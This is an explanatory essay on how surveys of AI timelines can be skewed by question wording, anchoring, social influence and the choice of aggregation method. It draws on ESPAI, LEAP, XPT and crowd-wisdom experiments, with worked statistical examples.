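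Respondents still seem to have a rough sense of how AI is going, but one loose enough that the wording can determine their specific answers. Arbitrary answers would not have given 2061 for HLMI in 2016 and 2060 six years later, or medians so close to Walsh's. If this explanation is right, wording should have less effect on people who have thought hard about the question. A survey could test this by also asking respondents how much thought they have given it.

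ESPAI's third way of estimating when AI will reach human-level performance is to extrapolate from past progress, without asking for a forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked for 10 years and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance, the remaining two thirds should take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This gives limited support to the earlier date, because each projection covers a single area of research rather than all tasks, ignores any acceleration, and relies on a fraction that nobody can measure.

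### Figures, scales and examples in the question

A number that appears in or near a question can pull answers towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% in the group that had seen 10 and 45% in the group that had seen 65, even though the number on the wheel had no bearing on the correct answer.

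The range of answer options can also change how people respond. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues reported a survey that asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", about 16% chose more than two and a half hours. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", about 38% chose a higher option. Respondents apparently took the range as a hint about what was normal.

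These experiments weren't about technology, so the effect may not be the same size in technology forecasts. But ESPAI's questions contain similar hints. Asking about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead suggests to respondents that the next half-century is the period of interest. Respondents also chose from a scale of likelihoods when asked whether AI that does nearly all research and development would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "even chance (41-60%)", which covers a fairly wide range of opinion and is also the obvious choice for someone with no opinion.

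When a forecasting question includes a reference figure, it's hard to tell whether the figure misled respondents or informed them. A respondent who learns a company's current revenue should use it, and a forecast that moves towards it has often improved. The figure leads to errors when it is out of date, as the revenue figure was in a survey by AI Digest, or when respondents adjust too little for future growth.

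Two questions in LEAP's spring 2026 survey provide a suggestive example. Both were about a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems: the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the baseline as 1.5 hours at the survey's launch on 20 April. One question was how high the figure would be by the end of 2026, and the other was when it would reach eight hours.

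| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The three groups nearly agree on the first question but are up to nine years apart on the second. The public's two answers are the hardest to reconcile. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3 hours by the end of December implies a doubling in a little over eight months, and at that pace the figure would pass eight hours around the end of 2027. If the pace implied by the experts' 2026 forecast held, the figure would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, but their median date was 2030.

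A forecaster can consistently expect fast progress this year and a sharp slowdown afterwards. Forecasts also have less room to differ over eight months than over a decade. But a shared starting point of 1.5 hours would help explain why the groups were so close on one question and not on the other. Since nobody randomised the figure, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from it. The organisers could find out by showing the baseline to a random half of the panel and later checking which half forecast more accurately. They would also need to keep the baseline current. METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

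Examples and definitions can also affect forecasts, because respondents use them to judge how demanding a milestone is. Müller and Bostrom had defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. ESPAI instead required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Earlier surveys had produced median dates between 2035 and 2050, while the most comparable question in ESPAI's 2016 round produced 2057. Grace found the later date surprising after several years of rapid progress, but less so given the stricter definition. This comparison is weaker than the randomised ones because the surveys also had different respondents. The two definitions also describe different events, so a consistent person should give them different dates.

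Wording doesn't always make a large difference. ESPAI included four versions of a question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes from AI, and AI Impacts reports medians of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The medians are this similar partly because people favor round numbers. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and the median stays at 5% until that share reaches about half. Some of the variation may also be reasonable, because the versions covered somewhat different events, and one was limited to the next 100 years.

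Survey results can also be misworded when they are reported. LEAP asked experts to predict what its panellists would say in 2030, but reported the result as if it were a plain probability. It corrected this after criticism recorded in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

### Which version to believe

When two equivalent questions get different answers, at least one set of answers is wrong. Nobody can consistently believe both that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years and that it will take 34 years to reach that chance. The experiment doesn't show which figure is wrong, and both could be. Even if the two versions had produced the same answer, that answer could still be wrong.

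Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance on whether fixed years or fixed probabilities lead to more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two, which is sensible given that uncertainty. If HLMI arrives between the two dates, the average will be closer than at least one of them and may be closer than both. If it arrives before both dates, the average will be worse than the fixed-probabilities answer. The headline year also depends on the wording the organisers choose. If they had given every respondent in 2023 the fixed-probabilities wording, the headline year would have been 2040 instead of 2047.

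The survey reports made the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) the headline and gave the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) as a separate result, even though the two might describe the same event. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that leaving the FAOL answers out of the main forecast was biased. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI date was 2047 and the FAOL date was 2116, and quoting the later date is about as justified as quoting the earlier one. Adamczewski suggests summarizing the forecast for full automation as a range, 2048 to 2103, which is less convenient than a single date but closer to what the respondents said.

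Even when each question is repeated unchanged, the shift in forecasts over time can depend on which question was asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier and the FAOL forecast moved 28 years later. A reader who saw only the HLMI forecasts would have concluded that opinion had barely changed, while one who saw only the FAOL forecasts would have concluded that researchers had become much more sceptical. Both forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, which better supports the common defence that repeating a question cancels out a steady bias, making changes over time meaningful even if the dates aren't. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 round, includes the claim that advanced AI is coming "sooner than we thought". Any such claim needs to compare answers to the same wording, and is much stronger if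 it holds for both questions.

For narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay, ESPAI randomly assigned respondents to either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities wording. As the outcomes become known, anyone with the individual answers can score the two groups separately and see which wording produced better forecasts.

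## How seeing other people's answers changes the forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance and then learns that most others gave it 70% may move towards 70% for two reasons. The forecaster may think the others know something, such as an unpublished lab result. Psychologists call this informational influence, and it can improve the forecast. The forecaster may also simply not want to stand out. This is normative influence, which changes what people say without giving them better grounds for it.

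Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes two classic experiments on conformity. In 1951 Solomon Asch found that people would give an obviously false answer to a factual question after seeing that everyone else disagreed with them. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955 with some participants in view of each other and others anonymous. People conformed in both groups, but significantly less when anonymous.

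Other people's answers can also mislead people who want to be accurate. Suppose three newsletters predict AGI in 2032, and all three took the date from the same researcher. A reader who counts them as three separate opinions is relying on social proof, which means treating other people's answers as evidence whether or not they carry independent information.

### What shared errors cost

Suppose that n people forecast the same quantity. Each person's error has a variance of s² (its average squared size, if errors are zero on average), and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance for the average forecast:

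variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is zero, this is s²/n, and the average keeps improving as people join. If r is above zero, extra people shrink only the (1 − r)/n part, and the variance can never fall below rs². Dividing s² by the whole expression gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate:

| Forecasters | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
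| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between people's errors (r) is 0.3, a crowd of 1,000 is equivalent to about 3.3 independent people, and adding another million would leave that figure at about 3.3. A correlation of 0.3 is within the typical range for people, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites as 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro also asked three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 questions that had resolved on Metaculus, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

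Forecasters' errors can be correlated even if nobody copied. If forecasters independently give an event a 50% chance and it happens, they are all off by 50 points in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 must come from surprises of this kind, and some from similar training data. The formula describes the harm from shared error regardless of what caused it.

When forecasters see each other's answers, each may become more accurate, which lowers the variance of their individual errors (s²), but their errors also become more alike, which raises the correlation between them (r). In a large crowd, the variance of the average forecast's error is close to rs². If r rises from 0.1 to 0.3, s² has to fall by two thirds just to keep the average as accurate as it was.

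### Experiments with shared estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on this trade-off. In Zurich, 144 students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and estimated six facts, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They answered each question five times and earned more money for closer estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on two others, and no information about others' answers on the remaining two.

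When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply, but the crowd's error didn't fall significantly. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the group's estimates. A range around the middle had to include about one more estimate on each side to contain the true value than in groups without feedback. The students still became more confident.

This looks worse for social influence than it is. For any set of estimates, the following is true by arithmetic:

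squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average of 105 has a squared error of 25, which equals the individuals' average squared error (650) minus the variance of their guesses (625). After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 100 and 110. The average is still 105, so its squared error is still 25, but the individuals' average squared error has dropped to 50 and the variance to 25.

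If the spread falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate. Becker reports that Farrell's 2011 re-analysis of the Zurich data found this. "Undermine" therefore seems too strong a word for what happened to the average. The main danger is that an outsider will take the narrow spread and high confidence as signs of accuracy.

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their estimates twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. Some networks were equal, with the same number of connections for everyone, and others were centralised, with one person having far more connections than the rest. A control group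 revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's answers.

In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual's error by 23%. The error of the group's median also fell, by 12%, and that of its mean by 10%. In the control group the spread fell by only 3%, so second thoughts alone don't explain the convergence. The centralised networks became more accurate when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and less accurate when it pulled the group away from it.

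If everyone in an equal network gave the same weight to their neighbours, the mean wouldn't change. It improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less, so the mean moved towards their estimates. The tendency was modest, with a correlation of 0.25 after Becker allowed for each person's distance from their neighbours' average. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), people also estimated more accurately after an online discussion, where they could converse freely rather than only see numbers.

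*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) reported a less favourable result for letting forecasters see others' answers. Da and Huang worked with Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. Users could normally see the site's consensus before answering, but in 2015 the site hid it from randomly selected users until they had made a forecast. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made by an ordinary user at about the same time, and compared the two groups' averages for 103 earnings announcements.

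The blind forecasts were less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate in 62 of the 103 cases. Chance alone would produce a result that good only about one time in 40, so the advantage is probably real, though not large. In a pilot with 13 companies, the blind users could revise their forecasts once they saw the consensus. The average of their original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and less accurate for two. The margins were often tiny. For Goldman Sachs, the original average was off by $1.668 a share and the revised average by $1.681.

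Because of these results, Estimize began hiding the consensus in November 2015 from everyone who hadn't yet answered. Its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the change and 64% of the time in the year after. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the site's users may also have changed.

### Why the experiments disagree

In all three experiments, people who saw other people's answers gave less varied forecasts and became more accurate as individuals. The results differed for the crowd's average, which stayed roughly the same in Zurich, improved in Becker's equal networks and got slightly worse on Estimize.

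Some of the difference between Becker and Zurich may be due to chance. Each condition in Zurich had only 24 sets of group answers, and Becker calculates that this was too few to detect an improvement of the expected size. The small sample doesn't explain the Estimize result, because the difference there went in the opposite direction.

One likely reason is that Estimize users have more private information, which is lost when they follow each other. People guessing the number of sweets in a jar all see the same jar, but an Estimize user may work for the company or shop there. If that user copies the consensus, a fact that nobody else had never reaches the average. The timing of the first answer matters too. Becker's participants all recorded their own answers before seeing anyone else's, while ordinary Estimize users arrived one after another and saw a consensus that already contained earlier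 users' mistakes. Da and Huang found that such mistakes were more likely to remain in the final consensus when more users had looked at it. They also found that the most followed users were no more accurate than the rest, whereas in Becker's networks the more accurate people had more influence.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a further explanation, based on how the first answers were distributed. They re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Where the first estimates were fairly symmetrical, groups did better when everyone had similar influence. Where a few people had guessed far too high, groups did better with unequal influence, because such guesses can badly distort a simple average. When the students in Zurich estimated the number of people per square kilometre in Switzerland,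 their mean was 2,644 and the true figure was 184. A person with extra influence is unlikely to be one of the few who guessed wildly, and so will usually pull the average back down.

Forecasts of AI milestones are often lopsided in this way, since some people answer "in 10 years" and others "in 500". A survey organiser can limit the effect of the 500s by taking the median, without relying on an influential participant or any discussion. The median of the students' first answers was 130, much closer to 184 than the mean was.

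### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is meant to keep the useful part of group discussion without the pressure to conform. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1950s, and organisations have used it for technology forecasts since. A facilitator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately. The facilitator then sends back a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, often with anonymous reasons from experts whose answers were far from the rest. The experts may revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle or a fixed number of rounds is over.

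Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without embarrassment, and lets people change their minds without losing face. The written reasons matter at least as much. If one panellist writes that a chip factory will open two years late, the others learn something they couldn't get from a median forecast of 2045 alone.

Delphi panels usually converge, and their organisers sometimes present this as a success, but a panel can converge even when no one has contributed new information. Suppose the five researchers from the earlier example, whose dates ran from 2030 to 2100 with a mean of 2056, each move halfway to that mean every time they revise their answers. The mean doesn't change, but the gap between the earliest and latest answers halves each time, from 70 years to less than nine after three revisions. The panel now appears to agree that the milestone will arrive between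 2053 and 2062. If it arrives in 2035, that date will be outside the final range, even though it was within the original one.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of Delphi. Participants influenced each other substantially, even though they were anonymous and even on questions of pure logic. Most of the learning came from participants who had been willing to say they were undecided. The group's final accuracy depended heavily on whether a question was tricky, meaning that people were likely to be confident in a wrong answer. This is a worry for technology forecasts, because a panel can't know in advance which questions are tricky.

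A Delphi study is more useful if it publishes the first-round answers as well as the final ones, because anyone can then score both rounds once the outcomes are known and see whether the discussion helped.

### Hidden figures and raised hands

On a forecasting website, a user who wants a good score should look at the consensus, and a leaderboard that ranks individuals rewards people for copying it. But the crowd's forecast benefits more if that user first writes down an independent answer. Estimize therefore asks for the user's estimate before showing the consensus. Metaculus can hide the community's forecast on a new question for an initial period, so that the first few answers don't influence later ones. X shows the running totals of a poll only to people who have voted, although everyone can see the replies underneath. A prediction market can't hide its consensus in this way, because traders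 need to see the price at which they are buying.

*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that people followed others substantially more when they saw one average than when they saw several separate estimates. A site that displays a single prominent percentage therefore probably encourages more imitation than one that displays the spread of answers.

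A live show of hands has none of these protections. People can wait to see what others do, and nobody records what they thought beforehand. They can make the same mistake even if nobody feels pressure to conform. Suppose that 100 people answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and that each has private evidence pointing to the right answer 70% of the time. The first two people both get misleading evidence 9% of the time. When this happens, the third person sees two votes for the wrong answer, sensibly gives them more weight than their own evidence, and votes the same way. Everyone after that does the same for the same reason.

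If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The group settles on the wrong answer 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) of the time, or about 16%. Economists call this an information cascade. A count of 100 secret ballots would give the wrong majority less than once in 10,000 times. Real audiences raise their hands more or less together, so the example exaggerates the problem, but people do look around before they commit. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt) also concludes that crowds do worse when people decide in sequence. Asking the audience to write down a probability before anyone raises a hand would avoid most of this problem with little extra effort.

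### Months of argument about AI risk

Students who had no firm opinion about Swiss borders readily changed their estimates when they saw a stranger's, but people with considered views on AI seem much harder to persuade. In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast alone at first, then in teams, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

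Experts and superforecasters still disagreed after exchanging millions of words, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, despite hopes that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to similar answers. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, nearly eight times as much.

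The organisers tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. Eleven, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical of AI risk, and the other eleven were concerned about it. After weeks of structured discussion, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Neither median had moved by more than about five percentage points.

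Poor conditions partly explain the stalemate in the larger tournament. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and some participants later said that they had little energy left by the time they met the other group. Comment threads are also poorly suited to settling complicated disagreements. These problems don't explain the second result as well, because that group was small and met solely for discussion.

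A better explanation may be that neither side saw a good reason to defer. Superforecasters had track records on other subjects, experts knew this one, and no outcome was going to settle the argument soon. On the short-range questions that have since resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The disagreement at least shows that participants didn't just conform to the other group. Months of shared information did little to reduce it, so it probably came more from different starting assumptions than from facts one side lacked.

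### Guessing what others believe

People can also be influenced by a consensus that is mostly imagined. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would be able to feel and perceive, and also asked them to guess the median forecasts (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Both groups gave a median year of 2050 for a 50% chance.

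Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the real medians, though they judged their own group accurately under the fixed-probabilities wording. They may have guessed early because people who expect dramatic progress talk about it more, and others mistake the opinion they hear most for the typical one. If so, a researcher who moves their forecast towards what "everyone thinks" could end up with an earlier date than most colleagues hold. The survey didn't test whether anyone adjusts their forecast this way.

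No published experiment appears to have measured social proof in polls about AI timelines. The studies of jars, borders and earnings make some effect plausible, but the XPT's results suggest it may be weak among people with settled views. Most ESPAI respondents had thought little about the arrival of HLMI, so they may be closer to the Zurich students than to the XPT's debaters. ESPAI respondents answer individually, but many will have seen headlines about earlier rounds. LEAP's panellists can read the published results of one wave before they answer the next. An organiser could measure the effect by showing the previous median to a random half of the respondents and comparing the typical answer and the spread in the two halves.

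AI models are a newer source of influence, and many forecasters may consult them in private. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But both were also moving towards the truth, and after Spiro allowed for that, the remaining link could not be distinguished from zero. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so the models may have influenced forecasters somewhat without the test detecting it.

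## How many answers become one consensus figure

Even when forecasters answer separately, the method of combining their answers can move the result by decades. ESPAI's best-known figure, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, is a useful example to trace because Adamczewski later combined the same answers differently.

### From raw answers to 2047

ESPAI didn't ask anyone about 2047. In the raw answers of 2023, the respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI a median of 20 years away. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within 40 years at a median of 50%. Grace and colleagues got from these answers to 2047 in three steps:

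1. They fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability.
2. For every future year, they averaged the probabilities on all 1,714 curves.
3. They read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

An analyst can't average one person's "20 years" with another person's "30%", so the first step gives each person a full curve. The analyst can then compare the curves at any year.

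A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared differences from the stated probabilities, which treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. When no curve fit all three points well, this method tended to produce one that matched two of them and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, turning odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

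He then refitted the data with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined forecast barely changed, so the choice of curve matters little here. He doesn't fully understand why, though it probably helps that most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Mean, median and pooling

The second step, averaging probabilities instead of years, matters much more. A few respondents gave enormous numbers of years, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so averaging them limits how much extreme answers can change the result.

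The obvious alternative is to take the middle probability for each year. Adamczewski did this, and he also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving the two questions equal weight, on the grounds that they ask about nearly the same thing. His table compares the result with the earlier method:

| Combined forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
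| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% year for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than in his rerun.)

Averaging the respondents' curves produces the absurd-looking year 2843. If a fifth of respondents think full automation is many centuries away, their curves stay near zero and the average can't pass 80% until those curves start to rise. The median doesn't depend on how distant those respondents' forecasts are, so it reaches 80% much sooner.

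Pooling accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied his preferred settings to HLMI and FAOL separately, he got 50% years very similar to the published ones. But his use of the median, rather than pooling, explains why his 80% year, 2103, is earlier than the 80% year for either question alone.

Adamczewski defends pooling the two questions despite their very different answers. He argues that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are 17 years apart for HLMI, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should publish those separately too. He also argues that readers will remember only one figure, whatever Grace and colleagues intend. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six of them for HLMI only and one for both.

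AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents a new analysis as an improvement on the original. The short summary suggested in that analysis is that AI experts expect full automation to become possible between 2048 and 2103. This range runs only from the 20% point to the 80% point, so it leaves a 40% chance that the true date falls outside it, half of that before 2048.

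The result also depends heavily on using the median. On the averaged curves, HLMI has about a 50% chance by 2048 and FAOL a little under 20%, so averaging the two would give roughly 35%, where the median gives 20%. By 2103 the average would be about 64% instead of 80%. The 55 years between those dates would then hold about 30% of the probability, half as much as in Adamczewski's summary. He says he has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, and that he chose it largely because it gives the same curve whether he takes the median of years or of probabilities.

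### How a median can hide two camps

A big difference between the mean and the median is a sign that the answers are lopsided or split. Adamczewski found that the FAOL answers were lopsided for 2040 and 2060, with a large majority giving very low probabilities and a minority giving high ones. For 2080 and 2100 they split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The HLMI answers never split as strongly. Some of the FAOL split may come from the difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings, since each cluster could contain more people who saw one wording than the other.

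Suppose that 51 people give an event a 5% chance and 49 give it 95%. The median is 5%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, although the other 98 haven't changed their answers. The mean moves only from 49.1% to 50.9%, but nobody in the group holds a view close to it. It is more useful to report that the group is split nearly in half.

The narrow confidence band around ESPAI's published curve doesn't show such a split either, because it describes only the average. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

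### Three rules on one example

Forecasters' probabilities for a single event can be combined without any curves. If three people give 1%, 10% and 60%, the mean is 23.7% and the median is 10%.

A third rule works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three forecasts have odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 3/2. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives their geometric mean, about 0.119, and turning that back into a probability gives 0.119/1.119, or 10.6%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call this averaging log odds.)

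The median and the geometric mean are close here by luck. Changing one forecast at a time shows how differently they behave:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, 10%, 60% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 60% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 0%, 10%, 60% | 23.3% | 10% | 0% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

Someone who answers 0.1% instead of 1% makes a claim ten times as strong. The change barely moves the mean and doesn't move the median, but it halves the geometric mean. That sensitivity is useful if the person has real grounds for 0.1%, but not if they typed the first small number that came to mind. A single 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else answered. Adamczewski couldn't use this rule for the ESPAI survey because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. He tried replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones,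 but the result then depended heavily on which cut-off he picked.

Another objection to averaging log odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome a third, so the total is 100%.

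Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a version of the geometric rule that rescales the results to add up to 100%, but the probability of one outcome then depends on how finely the others are divided. In the example, the first outcome gets 33.3% if the other two are listed separately and 32.5% if they are combined. Simple averaging avoids this problem, and Neyman notes that it often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of old data.

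The rules usually differ only modestly in accuracy on resolved questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of thirty forecasts per question generally did better than the mean. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested several rules on 899 resolved Metaculus questions using the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. With some forecasts weighted more than others, averaging log odds scored 0.116 and the median 0.121. Weighting seems to have made a bigger difference than the choice between those two rules, since one rule scored 0.120 without weights and 0.106 with them.

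### Pushing the answer away from 50%

All three rules share a weakness, which is that they ignore whether forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose that an event starts at even odds, and two analysts each find a piece of evidence that doubles the odds in its favour. Both say 67%, and every rule combines their forecasts into 67%. That is right if they both read the same report. But if they found independent evidence, anyone who knew both pieces would put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%.

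Extremising corrects for this by moving the combined forecast further from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula, where p is the combined forecast:

extremised forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

It raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, the analysts' 67% becomes 80%, a forecast of 10% becomes 1.2%, and 50% stays the same. With a = 1 nothing changes, and with a below 1 the forecast moves towards 50%.

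Baron and colleagues give two reasons why combined forecasts are often not extreme enough. First, errors near the end of the scale are lopsided. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a careless forecaster can overshoot by at most one point but can undershoot by fifty, so the mean comes out too low. This has little effect on the median. Second, sensible forecasters avoid extreme answers because they know they are missing information, but the group may have much of what each member lacks. This affects the median as well as the mean.

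They tested the formula on 80 two-option questions from a tournament on international events, which had 1,973 forecasters. For each question, they separated people who rated themselves as more expert from those who rated themselves as less so:

| Forecast combined | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, more expert | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Median, more expert | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
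| Mean, less expert | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Median, less expert | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. The medians needed a smaller push than the means, and forecasts from the less expert group, who presumably held back more, needed a larger push than the experts' forecasts. After the push, the less expert group's mean forecast was more accurate than the experts'.

These gains are probably overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose each value of a to give the best score on the same questions. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremising makes the score worse on such questions. Pushing 70% to 84.5% lowers the squared error from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't. This push improves the average score only if events with a combined forecast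 of 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

How much to extremise therefore depends heavily on who the forecasters are. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from a close-working team need little extremising, while those from widely different sources need a lot. Overconfident forecasters may need the opposite treatment, and Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best a was below 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that, under its model of how forecasters share information, a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to hurt, but isn't guaranteed to help.

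50% may also be the wrong point to extremise from. If events of some kind usually happen a third of the time, a forecast of 45% is already high, but extremising away from 50% would lower it. On the Metaculus questions, one method scored 0.111 when it extremised away from 50% and 0.106 when it extremised away from 36%, which was based on how often such questions had resolved as yes.

There is little case for a large push in long-range surveys of AI researchers. The respondents have seen much the same systems and papers, so they are likely to share errors. No HLMI forecasts have resolved that could be used to choose *a*, and a value that worked for elections a few months away could be quite wrong for machines several decades away.

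### Uncertainty and disagreement

If experts report their uncertainty as well as a best guess, an analyst can measure how much of the spread in a combined forecast comes from disagreement and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% a year and another expects 3%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each forecast has a variance of 1.5², or 2.25. The best guesses are each half a point from their average, which adds 0.25. The combined forecast therefore has a variance of 2.5, and 10% of that comes from disagreement.

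Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, did a more elaborate version of this with 69 economists. The economists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast the American economy overall and under each of those three paces of progress. For the overall forecast and for rapid progress, they gave a low and a high figure as well as a middle one. Karger and colleagues fitted distributions to these two sets of figures, worked out what they implied for slow or moderate progress, and split the total variance into four parts. For average annual GDP growth in the five years to 2030, these were:

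| Source of variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, for a given pace of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, for a given pace of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% |

Personal uncertainty therefore makes up about 84% of the total, far more than the half LEAP found across its own questions. The balance depends on the subject and how far ahead the forecast looks. For the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement for a given pace of AI rises to 39.7%.

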